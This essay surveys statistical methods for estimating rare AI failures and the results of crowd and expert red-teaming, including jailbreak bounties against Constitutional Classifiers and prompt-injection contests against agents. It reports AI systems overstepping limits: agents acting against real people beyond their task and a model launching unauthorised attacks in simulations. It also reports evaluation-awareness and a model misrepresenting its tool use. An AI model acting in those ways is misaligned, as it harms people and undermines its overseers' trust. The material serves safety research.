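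The ten wins by a single team also make the overall loss rate a poor guide to the early games. Without them, the loss rate is 0.44 percent and the probability of such a late first loss rises to 13 percent. People also noticed the figure of 459 only after the event, because it was striking. OpenAI could have published many statistics about the Arena, and we should expect some of them to have had a prior probability of 7 percent or less.

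### Estimating what testers have not seen

A record that contains some failures holds more information than a clean one. If testers have met many faults only once, there are probably others that they have narrowly missed. The statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with the idea, turned this into an estimate:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

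Suppose people play an engine 10,000 times and beat it 40 times. Four methods account for 18, 10, 5 and 3 of the wins, and four other methods won once each. The Good–Turing estimate gives the next win a 4 in 40, or 10 percent, chance of using a new method, and the next game a 4 in 10,000 chance of revealing one.

This works because a win removed at random from the 40 can stand in for the next new win. Its method is missing from the other 39 if that method won only once, which is true of four of the 40 wins.

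Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose that developers use the estimate, calculated from trial users' reports, to decide when to release software. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent, while the true chance of meeting a new fault averaged 27.7 percent. They call it an upper bound because it is too high on average. But it was too low in 47 percent of the simulated samples, so a single set of reports does not give a developer a guaranteed limit.

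In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A tester who has seen no crashes has no kinds of crash to count, so Böhme counted paths, the different routes that inputs take through the code. Any new crash also counts as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash.

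In Böhme's example, the fuzzer tested an image-decoding library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crash, but 447 paths had each appeared exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 1 in 142,000 per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to 1 in 1.3 million. For crashes alone, the rule of three would have given a smaller upper limit at 12 hours, about 1 in 21 million per input. The path estimate is more useful for judging whether the search is still uncovering new behaviour.

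Such estimates can miss a sudden breakthrough. Ten minutes into the same test, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements, and the forecast for minute 15 was 71.7 percent. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, because this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. The attacker in Go made a similar shift during training, from trapping ordinary large groups to trapping rings. Böhme also limits the claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so they don't cover a person using a different method.

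The estimate also depends on what we count as a new kind. Tseng and colleagues trained nine attackers in turn against KataGo, and each used a variation on the ring. Counting every variation separately gives nine kinds seen once each and an estimate of 100 percent, while counting them all as rings gives one kind seen nine times and an estimate of zero. Neither number is a sound forecast, because each attack was a response to the last repair and not an independent draw.

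### Bug bounties and newcomers

Software companies have much more experience inviting strangers to look for faults. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers for each security flaw they report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on the website HackerOne.

The number of bugs found in a programme was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers would find about 2.14 times as many bugs. But each researcher found further bugs in the same programme less and less often. That frequency fell faster than the total reward grew, so it paid to move to another programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for an older theory that each tester brings a particular set of skills and habits, finds the bugs that suit them, and then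 has trouble finding more.

They advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping researchers who have already done well. The history of KataGo fits this advice, since programs that started from random play found both exploits its many users had missed.

The figures are observational, so the exponent of 1.10 may exaggerate the effect of recruiting more researchers. Large companies with a lot of faulty software probably attract more researchers, and that alone would produce some of the pattern.

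Discoveries also slowed with time, roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme started. At week 20 a typical programme was receiving about three quarters as many reports as at week 10. Some researchers had left. For each new programme that opened in a month, existing ones received about 1.2 fewer reports. A company whose reports decline therefore can't tell from the count alone whether there are fewer bugs left to find or fewer people looking for them.

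### Forecasting from small tests

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test that found no failures by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every sampled answer was safe, some queries will have a higher elicitation probability than others.

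Their method, which most of the team developed at the AI company Anthropic, has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller fractions that matter when far more people use the model.

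Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It implies that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^−2. The exponent has halved, so we would expect p = 10^−1 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 0.32 for the worst of 100,000. A test that took one answer from each of the first 1,000 queries would very probably have produced no bad answers.

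Jones and colleagues tested forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

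The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten). If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These were errors in tiny probabilities, mostly for one exact harmful sentence. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key term. In 75 percent of its cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

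The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while companies handle billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but couldn't check it. They also assume that future queries come from the same population as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The method can therefore forecast what happens when many more people ask the same sorts of question. A forecast from ordinary Go games would have covered rings that formed by accident, but not an opponent who built one every time.

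### Methods from 2026

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) instead sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to produce an answer, that answer counts for one thousandth. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

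They also asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, first taking one answer to each and then 10,000. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. An automatic judge marked the answers. By the miss formula, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of the questions even if every answer were safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a measurement for one wording is a poor predictor for another.

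*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into several more common ones. If 10 percent of prompts pass a first level of severity, and 10 percent of those that pass each level also pass the next, then 1 in 10,000 prompts passes four levels. Eshra and colleagues estimated the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 tests by concentrating on prompts that had passed each level. The method needs a fault that appears by degrees, unlike the ring exploit in Go, where a near miss looks like any other heavy loss. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

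Testers may also want examples of a rare behaviour to study, as well as its probability. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce such examples. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training on them. That baseline still depends on finding the first examples.

OpenAI has worked on making the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. For problems whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time. On the problems where they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual set of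 difficult prompts, the method scored 92 percent and the prompts scored 54 percent. For GPT-5.4, though, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering could reduce.

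More realistic tests can still be too small to catch rare failures. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the miss formula, a simulation of one million conversations would miss it 90 percent of the time. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias afterwards, but this would still fail if a new model's abilities led people to use it in ways that don't appear in the old conversations.

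## Crowd red-teaming of language models and agents

In crowd red-teaming, AI companies invite outsiders to attack their systems, often for prizes, to learn what people can do when they try hard to make a model fail. Records of ordinary conversations include few such attempts. Participants usually look for a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a language model's safeguards.

In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, reportedly attacked models from eight companies in turns of about 50 minutes. Few of them can have had time to develop a method, since ArnieChipmunk needed about 150 games to beat Leela with White. People who shared jailbreaks online had no such time limit. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected and tested shared jailbreaks that year, and the oldest of the most effective ones had reportedly been online for about eight months, even though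 developers could read the same posts.

### Invited testers against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested a defence called Constitutional Classifiers on two crowds. The classifiers are extra language models that guard the main one. One checks what the user types, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model produced from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

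*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which Anthropic ran through the bug bounty company HackerOne. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. It counted about 183 as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

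Anthropic explained the system's design to the testers and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all ten questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Testers could usually revise a report once after hearing which answers had passed.

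None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and only nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports. The best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's more cautious figure of "over 3,000" matches the lower end of that interval.

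The strongest reports mostly exploited the grading by scoring well with answers that were less useful than they looked, much as Father had climbed the Leela leaderboard with draws. Another report's apparent universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker could have used the error just as Nagase used the gap in Selene's rules.

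The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, since a method that worked on some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason was that a person without scientific training would need reliable help with many steps. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60 percent chance of getting full details for each, the attacker gets all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. But someone who already knows nine steps needs help with only one, and attackers can use different jailbreaks for different steps.

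The bigger limitation was that the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, a rate that users would not accept in a product. A classifier that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so the trial showed only that a very strict version could withstand this crowd.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and reported the results in a blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time, and got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so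 with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, including a two-person team, did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that the team had a universal jailbreak, that another entrant's was borderline, and that the other two did not qualify. It paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

The success rate depends on who counts as a participant. Anthropic's main figures cover 339 people who passed at least one level. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, and about 1.2 percent of them passed every level. Of all 13,960 people who tried the demonstration, only 0.03 percent did. The larger group must include many people who were only curious, but the smaller one excludes anyone who worked hard and never passed the first level, so its rate overstates the crowd's success.

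### Whether the two results conflict

The public and expert trials involved a similar amount of work but differed in several ways, so it would be hasty to conclude that the public found in days what invited experts had missed in months.

| | Invited testers | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed a level |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
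| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Immediate, from a grader |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Probably far less |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic does not say in its post which classifiers the demonstration used. Sharma and colleagues also describe an updated version that covered chemical weapons and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Judging by its questions, the demonstration seems to have used this version or a similar one. If so, the public faced a defence that, unlike the prototype, had to let nearly all harmless requests through.

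Even without these differences, luck could explain the contrast. One of the 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 invited testers had the same chance, there would be a 58 percent chance that none of them found one. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, there would be a 28 percent chance of finding none in the invited testers' 4,720 hours.

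The other three winners are better evidence that the demonstration was easier. All three got detailed answers to every question, while no invited tester got full detail on more than six of ten. The grader's feedback probably helped them a great deal. As Anthropic points out, a real attacker would have to try out a model's instructions to learn whether they were right. Players learning the ring exploit in Go also lacked such feedback.

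### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic kept paying outsiders to attack new versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. Each campaign used eight questions and offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted a fault as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

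| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk faults | Faults per million queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Same, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Two stages, using signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

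The first version had the same basic design as the classifiers in the 2025 trials. This time testers found four attacks that worked on every question, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the second version took 100 hours. These figures count only the hours of testers who succeeded, so they can't be compared with the thousands of hours a whole crowd spends, mostly on failed attempts.

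The later versions seem harder to break. If all four were equally hard to break, the first would account for 13 or more of the 21 faults only about 4 percent of the time. The evidence for the newest version alone is weak, because at the first version's fault rate, the newest version's 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 faults on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time.

Rule changes also affect the comparison. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four questions and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria, which probably made their work more efficient. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. A tester whose attack worked on six questions would have had less reason to report it, even though Anthropic would have counted it as high-risk.

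A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that exist, as a footnote shows. No bounty hunter found an attack that worked on all eight questions for the third version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody has reported a universal jailbreak for the fourth version, which testers attacked for about 1,700 hours, less than half the estimated time for the first trial in 2025.

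Anthropic achieved this robustness without increasing refusals. In a month-long trial, the fourth version flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and it added only 3.5 percent as much computing as the first version did. By contrast, nine rounds of repair weakened KataGo's ordinary play.

A successful jailbreak can also leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74 percent. Under two attacks that got past the older classifiers, it scored 32 and 49 percent. Capturing a ring of stones in Go wins the game, but a jailbreak that counts as a success in a trial may still produce unreliable instructions. The gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the model's performance less.

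### The agent competition of 2025

An AI agent can read email, change files or buy things for its user, so an attacker may want it to take a forbidden action. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, rather than talking to the agent directly.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to attack AI agents, open to the public, that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several AI companies. Participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a clerk with access to medical records, without knowing the models' names. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break a stated rule of its job. An automatic judge made the initial decision,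 which participants could appeal to human experts.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these, or 3.4 percent, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. The paper gives a higher overall success rate, 12.7 percent, apparently because it divides by user sessions rather than single attempts. The rate was 27.1 percent for indirect attacks and 5.7 percent for direct ones.

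The $171,800 prize fund rewarded the total number of successes, as well as speed and being first. A participant with one good method had a reason to reuse it as often as possible, so the 62,000 successes must contain far fewer separate methods. Zou and colleagues warn that the failure rate of OpenAI's o3 may be inflated, because Gray Swan added the model late, when participants had already had weeks of practice.

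The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per rule, the models broke between 20 and 60 percent of the rules. With ten attempts, most models broke close to 100 percent. The attacks also worked on the two models that had not been in the competition. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, just as a high Elo rating gave Ding's fighting-game agents little protection.

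### Twelve published defences

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests. Their automated attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. One defence had a reported failure rate of 2 percent on a standard test, and a tailored attack raised it to 96 percent.

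One filter was harder to get past than the others, but a search program still got past it 71 percent of the time when the filter was used with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 percent, so some of the protection came from preventing useful work, as with Anthropic's prototype.

The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked five of the defences. The seven leading competitors shared $14,600, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, so competitors kept trimming attacks that already worked. The hundreds of successes are therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses people found.

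People and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of model, defence and task:

- At least one person succeeded on every combination.
- The search program succeeded on 69 percent, with up to 800 queries for each.
- Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the program did better than the other two.

The crowd's perfect score is partly due to its size. Hundreds of people could try each combination, while the program ran only once on each, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved its results. One expert did about as well as one run of the program. KataGo's users did worse than a program at finding exploits, but unlike the people in this contest, few of them were attacking the system.

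Success rates for individual models are hard to interpret because participants chose which challenges to work on and how often to submit. Against one model, they succeeded in 29 percent of submissions when it had no defence and 44 percent when it had one. The defence probably did not make the model weaker. Stronger competitors may have made more of the submissions against the defended version, although participants did not know whether a defence was present.

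### Expert time

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This avoids some of the problems of a crowd, because similar people attack each system and have a professional reason to keep going. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

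A 40-fold improvement is large, but the starting point was low. If an expert had needed ten minutes for the earlier model, the later one would have taken less than seven hours, about one working day. The real improvement may have been larger, because AISI's experts presumably became more skilled in those six months. But the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI reports progress only for certain models and kinds of request.

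These times are shorter than the 27 to 100 hours that successful bounty hunters reported to Anthropic. The systems and standards were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much better AISI's staff are. But it suggests that a crowd's total hours are a poor guide to how long one skilled attacker needs.

### Competitions in 2026

Gray Swan has turned its agent competition into a regular event. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results of a three-week round in March 2026. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

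That is 3.2 successes per hundred attempts, almost the same as in 2025, although the newer task was harder in at least one way. Failure rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 percent. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Dziemian and colleagues caution that these rates don't measure the risk in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. But each attack had only one chance to work within a conversation, while a real attacker might build up to the harmful action in several steps.

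In a smaller challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret (Willison 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, but nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written instructions never to reveal secrets or obey commands in response to an email.

At the rate of Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes, so luck cannot explain the difference. The newer model and the instructions may have made attacks harder. The single target may also have been a hard one, since the contest's participants failed to beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. People made an average of three attempts each, so few can have tried for long. By the rule of three, similar attempts would succeed less than 0.05 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of what an expert could do in a week.

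According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, Gray Swan held further rounds in April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week public bounty with large prizes, sponsored by several AI companies. Participants attack agents inside the software that companies release rather than in simulated jobs. That should answer some of the doubts about realism, but the report gives no results.

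### Time to the first success

People had spent about 2,600 hours on the demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers before anyone passed all eight levels, assuming their work was spread evenly over its duration. OpenAI Five first lost in the Dota Arena in game 459, after at most about 1,700 person-hours of play by teams of five, at 45 minutes a game. The two figures are surprisingly close for such different tasks, though both are rough and the demonstration required eight successes.

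Most agents failed much sooner than the classifiers. In Gray Swan's 2026 results, one in every 31 attacks succeeded, and even against Opus 4.5 about one in 200 did. The classifiers have a simpler task because they cover one narrow subject and can block anything that looks close to it, while an agent has to act on some of what it reads and ignore the rest.

### Concentration among a few people

In the Arena, about 0.9 percent of teams beat OpenAI Five, and one team had almost a quarter of the wins. The four winners of Anthropic's demonstration made up 1.2 percent of the people who passed a level. Successes against agents were far more common, but a few people still had a large influence.

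Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five, four of which each came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest would have missed its most general attack, but the total number of successes would have changed by less than 1 percent.

Total attempts are therefore a weak measure of how thorough a trial was. Prizes may matter more if they attract the right few people. The 2025 and 2026 agent contests both offered about $86 per participant, or $3 to $5 per success. Anthropic paid nearly $14,000 per winner in its demonstration. The organisers fixed most of the money in advance, so these are not market prices, but they suggest why a contest on easy targets collects thousands of successes and a contest on a hard one collects four. Contests also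 miss any valuable jailbreaks that people may prefer to keep to themselves.

### Spread to other people and other systems

Go players learned the ring exploit from diagrams on a forum. Contest organisers try to stop jailbreaks from spreading this way. Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks from the 2026 paper and shared the rest with developers and government institutes. Withholding attacks protects users, but it also means the contests can't show how quickly a method would spread in public. Within the contest, successes against several models began to rise faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found good methods and were reusing them.

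Attacks transfer between language models much more easily than between Go engines. The program trained to beat KataGo rarely beat other engines without further training. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weak model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

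The comparison slightly understates how well the Go attack works against other engines, since Pelrine, who could adapt the method as he played, won most of his games against Leela Zero. The range of 44 to 81 percent also comes from only 44 attacks. Still, the same text worked against nine models from different companies, which suggests that the models share a weakness, perhaps because companies train them to follow instructions in similar ways.

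### Survival after a patch

Crowd trials are least informative about how long a repair lasts, because organisers rarely ask the same people to attack the repaired system. Gray Swan provided partial evidence by rerunning attacks it had collected. They worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody had designed new attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so the lower figure shows only resistance to old ones.

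KataGo's repairs against the ring attack failed once researchers retrained the attacker. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues similarly defeated published defences, and experts outside the bounty programme broke Anthropic's third set of classifiers. Each defence had looked strong against attacks that its developers already knew or had paid for.

Unlike Wu, a company that runs a language model on its own servers can change it as soon as it notices an attack. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the demonstration so that participants had a fixed target. In normal use, it could investigate people whom the classifiers block repeatedly and update the system within a week, the time the winners needed to succeed. None of these trials tested how much these measures would help.

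## What release testing of AI systems can take from games

In most ways, a Go engine should be easier to secure than a language model, so a practice that barely works in Go is unlikely to be enough for a language model. One exception is that Anthropic can change its classifiers within days of noticing an attack, while Wu can't change a copy of KataGo that someone has already downloaded.

### How far the comparison holds

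Game engines and language models stay the same between updates, and an attacker can usually retry as often as they like. ArnieChipmunk resigned games against Leela after two or three moves to get a better opening, and someone attacking a language model can start a new conversation just as easily. ArnieChipmunk's failed games counted as losses, but a person who wants dangerous instructions needs to get them only once. A method that works 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts.

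Attacks are also easy to copy. Go players learned the ring exploit from a few diagrams, and copying a text attack may take no skill. In both fields, good average results can hide severe failures.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because making an AI system robust ought to be easy there. KataGo plays far better than any person, and its opponent has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn. Because the game is zero-sum, resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well. A language model may now outperform people in some subjects, but resisting attacks can conflict with performing well, and an attacker has far more inputs to choose from. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different messages of ten tokens.

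Unlike game engines, language models can also refuse requests, but each mistaken refusal makes them less useful. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin".

People also disagree about what counts as a failure. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. It then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.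 The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Wang and colleagues had a similar argument with Go players about the passing exploit, but they could cite the scoring rules that KataGo had trained under. There are no agreed rules for how much help from a language model is too much. Comparing a model's answers with those of weaker models is a sensible substitute, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

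Wu could take months over a repair because a lost game of Go hurts nobody, but an AI agent may do harm before anyone can repair it, even during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened the limits on internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing.

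A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for attacks and ban the attackers. They have to practise where the developer can see them, as the professionals who played Libratus did. A developer that lets people download its model can't monitor them this way.

Unlike a Go engine, a language model might behave differently because someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

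### Testing the version that users will get

Access to a frozen program helped some shogi professionals but not others, so it doesn't guarantee that testers will find weaknesses. A stronger reason to test the exact release version is that late changes can create faults. For example, a rule added to stop KataGo from passing too early made it lose in positions where it had to pass. Testers who had seen only the unpatched version would have missed this.

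Developers of language models save many versions, called snapshots, during training, and then add instructions and classifiers around the final one. Unless noted otherwise, the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the final snapshot. Some tests also used a near-final version of the instructions the model gets on Anthropic's website.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would make unauthorised attacks during simulated cyber evaluations (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks so they could measure what the model would attempt on its own. It made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

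Testing a model without its safeguards reveals the model's own tendencies but not how well the safeguards control them in the finished product. Testers found the programming error in Anthropic's 2025 trial only because they were attacking the whole system. Testers therefore need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and to the safeguards around them.

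Giving testers enough time is harder. The shogi professionals of 2015 had their opponents' programs for months, but Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 only twelve weeks after releasing Fable 5. A tester who spent as long on Fable 5 as the professionals spent preparing might not have finished before Fable 5.1 arrived.

### Adaptive attackers, human and automated

Developers learn little from testing a repair only against old attacks, but even an adaptive attacker often stays close to its initial strategy. In Go, attackers that could capture rings at the start kept finding new versions of that attack, while the gift exploit came from an attacker that couldn't. Testers should probably start from several different strategies. With human testers, that could mean hiring some who haven't seen the others' results.

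There is also a good case for using people and programs together in testing. A program found the ring exploit that KataGo's users had missed. The program rarely beat Leela Zero, but Pelrine could adapt the exploit to that engine.

Anthropic used both for Fable 5.1. The Anthropic system card gives these results for attacks on its cyber safeguards:

| Tester | Attacker | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
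| Anthropic | Automated | Up to 400 calls per attempt, eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Gray Swan | Automated | 24 code files and 200 questions | No working exploits, useful answers to two questions |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly people | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, 11 possible breaks |
| 10a Labs | People and programs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use |

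Anthropic reviewed the 11 possible breaks and decided that its policy allowed all the requests. In four of them the testers got a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Such cases are useful because they force the developer to decide where its limits are. An automated attacker with a fixed definition of success might not have reported them.

Anthropic's automated attacker had only 400 calls, a small number by the standards of attacks on Go engines. If Wang and colleagues had stopped training their Go attacker much earlier, they might have concluded that deep search was a good defence. Anthropic's attacker needed less practice because it was a language model that could already imitate a human tester, but 400 calls may still be too few to find an unusual method.

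### Reporting the attacker's effort

An attack's success rate means little unless we know how much effort went into it. After KataGo had gone through nine rounds of repair, a separately trained attacker won more than 60 percent of its games against it at 256 visits, using about 500 GPU-days of training. Tseng and colleagues report that attacking KataGo at 1,024 visits, four times as much search, took slightly more than four times as much computing. But the attacker trains only once, while KataGo's user must run the extra search at every move.

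Tseng and colleagues propose judging robustness by whether the engine makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, how much computing it takes to train a successful attacker, and how well the engine can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. In tests of language models, the obvious equivalent of the attacker's computing is the time that skilled people spend attacking the model.

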